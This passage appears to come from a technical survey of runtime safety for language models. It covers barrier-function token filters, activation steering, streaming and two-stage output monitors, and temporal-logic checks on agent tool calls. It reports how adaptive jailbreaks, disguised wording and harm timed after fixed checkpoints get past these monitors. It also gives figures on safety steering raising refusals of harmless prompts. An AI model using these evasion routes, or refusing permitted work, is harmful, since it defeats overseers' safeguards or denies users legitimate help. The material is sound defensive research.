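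The guarantee requires at least one permitted token at every step and a text that starts on the safe side. If h starts at −0.5 and γ is 0.2, the condition only requires h to be at least −0.4 after one token, −0.32 after two, and so on, so the text may stay on the unsafe side forever.

Miyaoka and Inoue tested whether the filter could keep text from Llama 3 8B positive. The classifier was a RoBERTa network for the sentiment of tweets, and h was its score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". They chose 50 five-token openings from Reddit that the classifier rated positive but that Llama continued in a non-positive way without the filter. The system then added up to 30 tokens to each opening, and another language model rated the results.

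| γ | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (h may never fall) | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 1 (plain blocking) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |

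The strictest filter rejected hundreds of candidates for every token it accepted, and one of its texts ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Miyaoka and Inoue recommend a γ strictly between 0 and 1, but plain blocking scored about as well as these intermediate settings on both ratings. This test therefore gives little evidence that limiting how much h can fall helps.

Checking every token can also reject a sentence that starts badly and ends well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version of the filter that generates three tokens at a time and checks only the end of each block. They compared it with a method that generates K blocks and keeps the one with the best score, even if that score is unacceptable. With K = 2, 30% of that method's texts were not positive, compared with none of the filter's. With K = 5, neither method produced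 a non-positive text, but the filter took 0.42 seconds per token and the other method took 1.05.

### Counting layers as time

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, put the filter inside the network. They treat the passage through the layers as continuous time, so that the small change each layer makes to a token's list becomes a rate of change. They also add one extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller steer its list y₁ on the way through the layers:

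dy₁/dt = u
dyᵢ/dt = attention + feedforward, for every other token i

In each layer, *attention* mixes information between tokens and *feedforward* processes each token separately. The full equations also keep every list on a fixed ellipsoid. The margin h is the toxicity limit minus the score, which depends on the last token's list.

The action u moves only the first token, so it doesn't appear in dh/dt. As with the cart's plain distance from the wall, the solution is to go one derivative further. Define h₁ = dh/dt + αh and require

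dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁h₁.

If h₁ starts at or above zero, it stays there, so dh/dt ≥ −αh at all times. This keeps h at or above zero too, provided it started there.

By the theorem, a suitable u always exists under two assumptions. The toxicity score must have a non-zero slope on the edge of the safe set and just outside it, and steering the first token must be able to change the last token's motion in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the second assumption holds for almost every choice of the network's attention weights. It can fail only where a certain determinant is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of the weights and isn't zero everywhere, so the weights that make it zero have no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

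A non-zero effect can still be very small. In the example from the proof, where the last token attends equally to all tokens, the effect's strength is H/(k√D), for H parallel attention units, k tokens and D numbers per token. With 32 units, 1,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, this is 1/2,000. The theorem places no limit on how large a change the controller may make.

Time in this model is measured in layers rather than tokens. Each run from the first layer to the last produces one token, and the software then appends that token and starts a new run at time zero. The guarantee therefore covers a whole answer only if every run starts in the safe set. A real network also has a limited number of separate layers, so a controller could act only at intervals, which reintroduces the gap between continuous and sampled control. Silvestre and colleagues prove that a safe action exists, but they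 do not design a controller or report any experiments.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, designed a controller for this model that also keeps h above a chosen positive margin. They simulated a network with only two tokens, each a point on a circle, and compared their filter with an ordinary second-order barrier filter over 150 runs. h never became negative with either filter. The median of the lowest h in each run was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one, but the new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of runs with the new filter, h fell below 0.1, the margin guaranteed by the continuous-time theorem. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation updates the action only at intervals. When an adversary disturbed the steered token slightly, h became negative in 18%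 of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one.

*Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) also treats layer depth as time, and computes the least effort needed to move a population of tokens from one distribution to another. It leaves steering at a limited number of layers to future work.

### Correcting activations during generation

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference, return to a clock that counts tokens. Their state zₜ is the list of activations at layer 20 for token t. Four small networks each compute a margin from zₜ, and a smooth version of the minimum combines the four margins into one h. If h(zₜ) is negative, the filter replaces zₜ with the closest zₜ′ that satisfies

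∇h · (zₜ′ − zₜ₋₁) ≥ −αh(zₜ),

where ∇h is the slope of h at zₜ. The model then continues from zₜ′. To a first approximation, the corrected activations must have a larger margin than those of the previous token, by at least α times the size of the violation. The solution is a short formula, so the filter needs no search.

Tran and colleagues trained the margins using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, which they disguised with nine known attack methods. HarmBench's classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and every token in the response received the same label. This gave about 2.75 million labelled lists per model. The tests used 80 kinds of harmful behaviour that were not among the 320 in the training data. They also included an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model and was not used in training.

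The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
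| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. That success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points across the five training runs. General-knowledge scores changed by less than two points on all four models.

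Tran and colleagues conclude that the method preserves usefulness, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half of its ability to solve maths problems. It lost just as much under three other steering methods and at a tenth of the steering strength, so a gentler setting wouldn't solve the problem. A stronger setting makes the loss worse. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on this model from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77%, lowered the general-knowledge score from 56% to 38% and left the model able to solve only 7% of the maths problems.

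The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needs one. SaP, an earlier method that uses flat boundaries and searches for a correction step by step, takes 191 milliseconds. Engineers can also train barriers separately and combine them. On Qwen2-1.5B, a barrier trained on one of 14 risk categories reduced the rate of harmful responses across all the categories from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%. Combining all 14 barriers reduced it to 0.9%.

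### Going back a few tokens

Unlike a cart's movement, generated text can be undone if nobody has seen it yet. *CARE* (2025) deletes a harmful passage and has the model criticise its own answer before trying again. If it deletes too little, the remaining text may lead the model back to the same harmful answer.

*RBCBF*, also from ICML 2026, treats a final violation as the result of risk that builds up over the whole text. It uses this accumulated risk to decide how far to roll back the text, then adjusts the next-token probabilities to satisfy several rules at once. In tests with prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, it produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods, and violations recurred much less often.

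### Predicting how a response will end

BarrierSteer reacts to the current activations. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, which instead estimates whether the text will become unsafe later. BRT-Align adapts the safety value function V but leaves out the controller, so V is the smallest margin the text will reach if nobody intervenes. V ≤ 0 therefore means that the response will turn offensive if left alone, though intervention may still prevent this.

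A RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets estimates the probability that the text is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. Karnik and Bansal remove the randomness by assuming that the model always picks the most probable token. They also keep only the last token's activations at layer 20, although the model itself uses all the earlier tokens. A network then learns to estimate V from recorded responses.

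As a monitor on Llama2-7B, the main version flagged 98.5% of the offensive responses but also 25% of the harmless ones. If one response in ten were offensive, about 70% of its alarms would be false. Neither comparison method was useful as a monitor here, because SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control flagged almost nothing. Karnik and Bansal report that warnings came an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

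BRT-Align also works as a filter. When V falls to a threshold, it tries random changes to the activations within a fixed radius and keeps the one with the highest V.

| Model | First alarm, average token | Offensive responses made inoffensive | Offensive share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 85% | 8.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 10 | 73% | 9.9% → 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 12 | 69% | 7.5% → 3.4% |
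| Falcon-7B | 7 | 54% | 3.9% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 67% | 1.9% → 1.7% |

The last column measures the benefit better. On gpt-oss-20b, SaP and RE-Control also made 40% of the offensive responses inoffensive, but the offensive share of all responses did not fall, presumably because other responses became offensive.

BRT-Align ran two to four times as fast as the other methods on average. Its steered responses were less closely related to their prompts, especially on Ministral-8B, where the similarity score was 0.42, compared with 0.55 for SaP.

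### The gap between the score and the harm

The cart's h follows from its distance, speed and brakes, and an engineer can test it by braking the cart. For text, h is whatever the classifier computes. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes the token filter as ensuring that text does not violate constraints such as toxicity thresholds. This is correct for the threshold, but the theorem doesn't cover harmful text that the classifier scores as safe, so the filter can let such text through.

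Miyaoka and Inoue's filter ensures that the sentiment classifier rates every filtered text as positive. But when a language model rated the same texts, their average positivity was only 0.35 to 0.39 at most settings, compared with 0.24 without a filter. Miyaoka and Inoue accept that a classifier trained on whole texts may misclassify unfinished ones, and they call for more objective evaluation.

The other experiments lack such a second judge of harm. Karnik and Bansal use the same classifier to train V and to decide whether a response is offensive, and Tran and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier to label the training data and to score the results. A strange response can therefore still score well. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, the original response asked the reader to imagine being a child who had been raped, which is disturbing but may well be an appeal for sympathy. The steered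 response asked how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

Attackers can exploit the gap. BarrierSteer's theorem applies equally to the known attacks and the adaptive one, but on Gemma the known attacks succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. The difference comes from what the learned margins miss and how well the correction works in practice, which the theorem does not account for.

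According to the abstract of *BarrierSteer* in the ICML listing, the guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. Tran and colleagues add that it applies to activations and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the text. Karnik and Bansal note that their method works with any classifier, but that the one they used leaves out misinformation and encouragement of self-harm. A better classifier would catch more harmful text, but whether some text is harmful depends on facts outside it. For example, after "Taken together, these two drugs are", the next token may be "safe" or "deadly", and which one is harmful depends on the drugs.

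The same example raises a second objection, that one token can reverse the meaning of a text. Barrier theory for vehicles assumes that a small change of state has a small effect on h. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter doesn't need this assumption to block a bad token, because it computes h for each candidate directly. But without a limit on how far h can fall in one step, there is no guarantee that a permitted token will exist later. In a large vocabulary some token will usually pass, but it may be irrelevant to the text, such as a hashtag.

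Methods that steer activations depend more on continuity, because they use the slope of h to choose a correction. Tran and colleagues reply that their margins are smooth by design, and that they recompute h after every token, so they rely on the approximation for only one token at a time. But the software still has to pick a single token, and a small change in the activations can change which one.

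In the layer-time model, h depends on the predicted next token, so it can jump when the prediction changes. Silvestre and colleagues suggest replacing such a score with a smooth approximation. Singh and colleagues show that if the approximation is wrong by at most η, the filter must keep a margin larger than η. If the true score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the predicted token changes, any continuous approximation is wrong by at least 0.4 somewhere near the jump. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, the filter would then have to keep the approximate score below 0.1.

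## When should text be checked as it is generated?

A *streaming monitor* only reads a language model's answer as it is generated, whereas a token filter changes what the model writes. If the text looks harmful, the monitor raises an alarm and the software around the model stops the answer. The monitor can check the text after every token, after every sentence, at fixed checkpoints, or once the answer is complete.

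A check at the end can use the whole answer, but until then the software must either keep the user waiting or show text it may have to withdraw. At 40 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 25 seconds to generate. Checking more often stops harmful text sooner but adds more chances for a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability 0.1%, independently of the other checks. A harmless answer then gets through n checks with probability 0.999ⁿ. For an answer of 1,000 tokens:

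| Schedule | Checks | Harmless answers stopped | New text per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 1,000 | 63% | 1 token |
| Every short sentence | 100 | 10% | 10 tokens |
| Fixed checkpoints | 20 | 2% | 50 tokens |
| After completion | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 tokens |

In practice, errors are correlated, because two consecutive checks read almost the same text. If the errors always coincided, even 1,000 checks would stop only 0.1% of harmless answers. An e-process could limit the total share of harmless answers stopped, but only if the designer knew how the scores behave on average in harmless text.

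A simpler solution is to set the alarm threshold based on whole conversations, as some robot monitors do with whole runs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors at the AI company Anthropic, choosing each threshold so that the monitor refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The threshold has to be higher than for a single check, so the monitor misses more harm.

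### Checking every token

A classifier trained on complete responses does badly when it runs after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier this way. Its macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was 92.8 out of 100 on complete test responses. When it ran after every token, the score fell to 78.6, and it flagged 37% of the harmless responses.

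The *Streaming Content Monitor* (SCM) learns from labels on individual words. Its training data, called FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompts with responses. A language model marks the harmful sentences, and software then labels words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. During training, a second output classifies the complete response, and the network is penalized if that output is "harmful" but no token has a high score. This teaches the monitor to predict whether a response will turn out to be harmful.

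The version with 7 billion parameters had a macro F1 score of 97.5 and flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. SCM had processed an average of 18% of a harmful response when it flagged it.

SCM stops a response at the k-th flagged token. Raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so false flags accumulate over long answers. If each token in a harmless answer had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a monitor with k = 5 would stop 0.4% of 1,000-token answers and 97% of 10,000-token answers.

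Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, find where a response becomes harmful by cutting it off after each token and having several language models complete it. A token passes the first test if a classifier judges at least 85% of the completed texts unsafe or controversial. But some models produce harmful text from almost any beginning, so another model must also judge the text up to that token unsafe as it stands. They label the first token that passes both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

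The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, raises an alarm only if two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this rule would stop about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token answers, compared with 63% if a single flagged token were enough. The real benefit is smaller because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together.

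Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 scores are about two points lower than those of the version that reads complete responses. In 86% of 813 annotated responses, its first flag fell in the sentence where human annotators saw the harm begin. Text in which a model reasons before it answers is harder to judge. In about two thirds of 569 such examples, the monitor detected the harm within the first 128 tokens.

The streaming version also needs less computation. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the full-response version rereads the entire answer so far at every check. If it checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, it reads 16,896 tokens in total, while the streaming version reads each token once.

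Stopping early is useful only if the text is harmful or about to become so. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 responses. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to single keywords. SCM's training encourages it to predict harm, so an early stop isn't always a mistake. But the 18% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the monitor detected harm quickly or stopped without enough evidence.

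Fang and colleagues' monitor, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts from a classifier for complete responses and a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the classifier's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compare how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe examples, and typically keep the 32 that best separate the two. Each new token's risk score is a weighted sum of these features. NExT-Guard's stopping points were closer to the human ones. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful responses in three test collections.

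| Monitor | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM-7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, complete responses | 63.7 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two collections combined, it does slightly worse than Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream. SCM had an F1 score of 97.2 for harmful responses on FineHarm's test set, but much of that accuracy didn't carry over to other data.

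### Checking every sentence

A single token often means little without the rest of its sentence. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that checks the text after each sentence. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful responses, they chose more of the partial texts from around the point where the harm begins.

Averaged over five test collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream averaged 70% and 9.3% in the same tests. The software splits text at punctuation, so these "sentences" are short. The average response in the delay tests had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, so two sentences are about 20 tokens. SentGuard raised the alarm after processing between 5% and 27% of a harmful response, depending on the collection.

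The false-alarm rate also varied, from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. SentGuard caught 96% of Safe-RLHF's harmful responses after the first sentence, but part of that speed may come from a tendency to flag responses early whether or not they are harmful.

Training on partial text matters for this schedule too. Yu and colleagues took four classifiers designed for complete responses and ran them after every sentence in their own test collection, StreamSafe. The classifiers flagged between 27% and 59% of the harmless responses. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, flagged fewer than 10% but caught less than a third of the harmful responses within two sentences.

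### Fixed checkpoints and late harm

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much can be learned from checking a partial response once. Seven open-weight models answered about 6,000 prompts, and a language model judged 3.7% of the 41,944 responses harmful. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful response from any model. A system that rejects every suspicious prompt would therefore mostly block harmless answers.

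Five classifiers were trained on complete responses, then tested on the first 10% of each response, the first 20%, and so on. Their scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.04 here. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response scores. The best one, Llama Guard, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it.

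This result seems to contradict that of Li and colleagues, whose full-response classifier did badly on partial text, but the two tests counted errors differently. Mishra and colleagues scored each checkpoint separately, whereas Li and colleagues counted flags at any token towards stopping the response, so errors from hundreds of checks accumulated.

The stated weakness of checkpoints is that they can miss harm that comes late. An attacker who knows the schedule can have the model open with a harmless introduction, or delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint. If the last checkpoint is at token 200, an answer that turns harmful at token 201 won't be stopped. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the text before the first checkpoint, which keeps users from seeing early text before it is checked but doesn't help with late harm. A final check would catch late harm, but the user may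 have already read the text by then.

They did not run a monitor that stops responses, so they have no figures for how many harmless answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text would still reach users. A live system also can't place a checkpoint at 30% of an answer, because the answer's length is unknown until generation ends.

### Two-stage monitors

Running a large classifier on every token takes a lot of compute. A *two-stage monitor* runs a lightweight check all the time and calls the large classifier only when that check finds something suspicious.

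The check that uses less compute is often a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of the language model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

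Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on labels that apply to whole conversations, but a harmful answer usually begins harmlessly. Penalising the probe for giving such a beginning a low score would teach it to give high scores to harmless openings. They therefore give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm. For example, if one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, which still counts as harmless.

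The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic without letting it intervene. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have led to a refusal, so the probe can use a much lower threshold than a monitor that blocks answers directly.

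The table compares this system with three earlier designs. An attack counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
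| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Checking the prompt and answer together helps catch disguised text. For example, attackers told a model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

The new design clearly saves computation, but the evidence that it protects better than the previous two-stage design is weak. Testers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts, compared with roughly 1.7 expected at the previous design's rate. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, none of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38%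 reported for an earlier system, but their own implementation of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. These rates are far below SentGuard's 7.4%, partly because most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons, whereas safety test collections contain many borderline cases.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage Google DeepMind monitor for cyberattack requests. A probe first scores each prompt. Prompts with a low score pass, those with a high score trigger an alarm, and a larger model decides the cases in between. When the larger model handled about 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than for either stage alone, although the error bars are wide. One version had a lower error than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. A two-stage monitor can still miss a harmful prompt if the first stage gives it a low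 score.

This monitor reads prompts, not generated text. Its probes did poorly on long texts when trained on short ones, a problem that also matters for long answers. If a probe averages its scores over 10,000 tokens, ten harmful tokens barely change the result. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the highest score, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Their methods still don't greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

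According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage detects sensitive topics such as biology rather than attempts to evade the safeguards.

### What trigger theory adds

A two-stage monitor resembles periodic event-triggered control. The probe tests a trigger rule at every token, and the larger classifier runs when the rule fires. Zeno behaviour (infinitely many events in a finite time) can't occur, because the rule fires at most once per token. But computing time limits how often checks can run. At 40 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 25 milliseconds, so a classifier that needs 36 milliseconds can't finish each check before the next token.

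The safety margin between checks is harder to apply to text. For the cart, limits on speed and acceleration determine how far h can fall before the next check. If each token could lower a text's margin h by at most D, the monitor could safely wait h/D tokens. With h = 0.4 and D = 0.05, that would be eight tokens. No such bound is known for language models. One token can reverse the meaning of a text, so D may be as large as the whole range of the score, in which case the monitor would have to check every token.

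Averaging scores over several tokens limits how fast the result can change, so a monitor can skip some checks. If each token's score lies between 0 and 1, a 16-token average can rise by at most 1/16 per token. Starting from 0.25, it needs at least four tokens to reach a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor could skip the next three checks without delaying an alarm. However, a dangerous instruction can be complete before the average reaches the threshold.

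### Holding text back

Even without a bound on D, the designer can guarantee that users see only text that has passed a check. The software holds new text in a *buffer* and releases it only when the answer up to that point has passed. This guarantee holds however much a single token can change the meaning, although the classifier can still be wrong.

Without a buffer, the user sees everything the model writes before the alarm. If the model generates 160 tokens per second and a 36-millisecond check runs every 50 tokens, about 56 unchecked tokens can reach the user.

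The buffer doesn't have to slow the answer much, because the model can write the next piece while the classifier checks the previous one. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses with an average of 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Pausing the model for every 36-millisecond check added 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the model could write the next ten tokens, which takes at least 62.5 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the first piece, which takes a quarter of a second to write at 40 tokens per second.

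A buffer also leaves time for a rollback. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test that combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, using a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. On mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as measured with another language model. Rollbacks added an average wait of 70 tokens. When the model reasoned before answering, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the added wait was 101 tokens.

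A one-sentence buffer is too short when several sentences are harmful only in combination. The software has already released the earlier steps of a dangerous recipe by the time the last step reveals its purpose. A longer buffer catches more of these cases but increases the delay, and buffering the whole answer means checking it only after it is complete. An attacker can also spread a request over several conversations, which no buffer for a single answer can detect. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore combines real-time blocking with automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

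## How are rules enforced on an agent's tool calls?

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tool calls, and each call gives the surrounding software a natural place for a check. A call arrives as a complete unit, with a tool's name and labelled arguments such as a payee and an amount, so a program can read it without interpreting prose. It also comes before its effect, since no money moves until the software executes the call. As Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it leads to. (In this field, a "monitor" usually includes the part that blocks a call, which makes it a safety filter.)

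Judging a tool call often requires knowing what happened before it. A payment, for example, may be fine if the user has confirmed it but a serious mistake otherwise. Checking the final answer may not be enough either. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent answers the same question about some code in the same words. The agent searched and read the files first in one run but retrieved nothing in the other, so only the trace shows which answer was backed by evidence.

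### One rule as an automaton

Take the rule "no payment before confirmation". *Temporal logic* expresses such rules with two ingredients, which *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) defines. *Atomic propositions* are simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this call is a payment". *Temporal operators* relate one step to others. The rule becomes

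always (payment → once confirmation),

where "once" means "at some earlier step". Classical temporal logic describes runs that never end. The version for finite traces, LTLf, describes runs with a last step, like an agent's session.

Software can translate such a formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one step at a time, as *SpecGuard* (2026) explains. The monitor never has to reread the trace, because the current state holds everything the rule needs. This rule needs three states:

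| Current state | After a confirmation | After a payment | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Confirmed | Violated | Waiting |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is a trace of five steps:

| Step | Proposed call | State before | Outcome | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | Waiting | runs | Waiting |
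| 2 | Pay the supplier €400 | Waiting | monitor blocks it | Waiting |
| 3 | Ask the user, who confirms | Waiting | runs | Confirmed |
| 4 | Pay the supplier €400 | Confirmed | runs | Confirmed |
| 5 | Pay a stranger €9,000 | Confirmed | runs | Confirmed |

At step 2, the payment would take the automaton to "Violated", so the monitor blocks the call and leaves the state unchanged. If it recorded the attempt as a payment, the automaton would stay in "Violated" and the agent could never pay the invoice. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from completed effects. A blocked attempt belongs in the audit log, but the monitor shouldn't treat it as a completed effect. Resetting the monitor after every rejection instead could erase a valid approval.

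Step 5 follows the rule, but it is obviously not what the user wanted. The rule has to tie each payment to its own confirmation:

for every payee p and amount m: always (payment(p, m) → once confirmation(p, m)).

A logic with variables like these is called *first-order*. A fixed table can't list every possible payee, so the monitor has to store the confirmed values as they come in. A *metric* logic adds time limits, such as requiring the confirmation to be less than 24 hours old.

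### What blocking can enforce

A rule is a *safety property* if every violation becomes irreparable at some particular step. "No payment before confirmation" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the call that would break it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, credit Schneider with showing that a monitor that can only observe a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties.

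A monitor cannot enforce a rule such as "Send a receipt after every payment" by blocking a call, because the agent can still send the receipt as long as the session continues. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, keeps such an obligation open, reminds the agent when the session is about to end, and records a failure if the agent never sends the receipt.

A deadline makes a required call easier to enforce. If the agent must send a receipt in the next call after a payment, the monitor can reject every other call. The agent may still stop without sending the receipt, so to guarantee one, the software has to send it itself.

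Rules can also trap an agent. Suppose a second rule forbids all emails, including receipts, until a manager has approved them. An agent that pays without this approval has no permitted next call. ContrAgent tests in advance whether all its rules can be obeyed together, but these two rules pass the test because an agent that never pays obeys both. A shield would look ahead and forbid the payment until the manager had approved the emails.

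### Four systems compared

| System | Form of a rule | When the check runs | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, conditions, response | before a call, after its result, at the end of the task | stop, ask the user, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider |
| Agent-C | "before", "after" and "sequence" rules that can query a database | while the model writes the call | delete the call and generate another |
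| VIGIL | six forms of ordering rule, which can link values in different calls | before the call runs | deny the call and point to the step at fault |
| ContrAgent | an assumption and a guarantee in LTLf | before the call runs, and again on its result | block, redirect, or ask a human |

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has the simplest rules. One example rule requires the user's approval for any transfer to someone outside the family. The other three systems make it easier for rules to refer to earlier steps. In Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*), a rule can require that before the agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer by email and the lookup returned the order's owner. A VIGIL rule can require that the file an agent uses now is the same file it validated earlier. ContrAgent separates assumptions from guarantees,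 which helps to assign blame. If a refund goes wrong because the authorisation service returned bad data, the assumption failed but the agent met its guarantee.

Agent-C intervenes earliest, as soon as the model has written a tool's name and arguments. It uses a *solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to test whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again. After too many failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error message instead. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeyed the rules before, it still does after any call that Agent-C allows. Commercial models don't give outsiders the access needed to delete a call, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. On retail tasks with a small open model, deletion cut wasted tokens per model call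 from 257 to 18.

To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. AgentSpec's rules matched 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the flaw being tested. Human reviewers then let 58 of the 333 programs run because the programs looked harmless. In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these tests don't show how the rules would handle a risk that nobody had listed.

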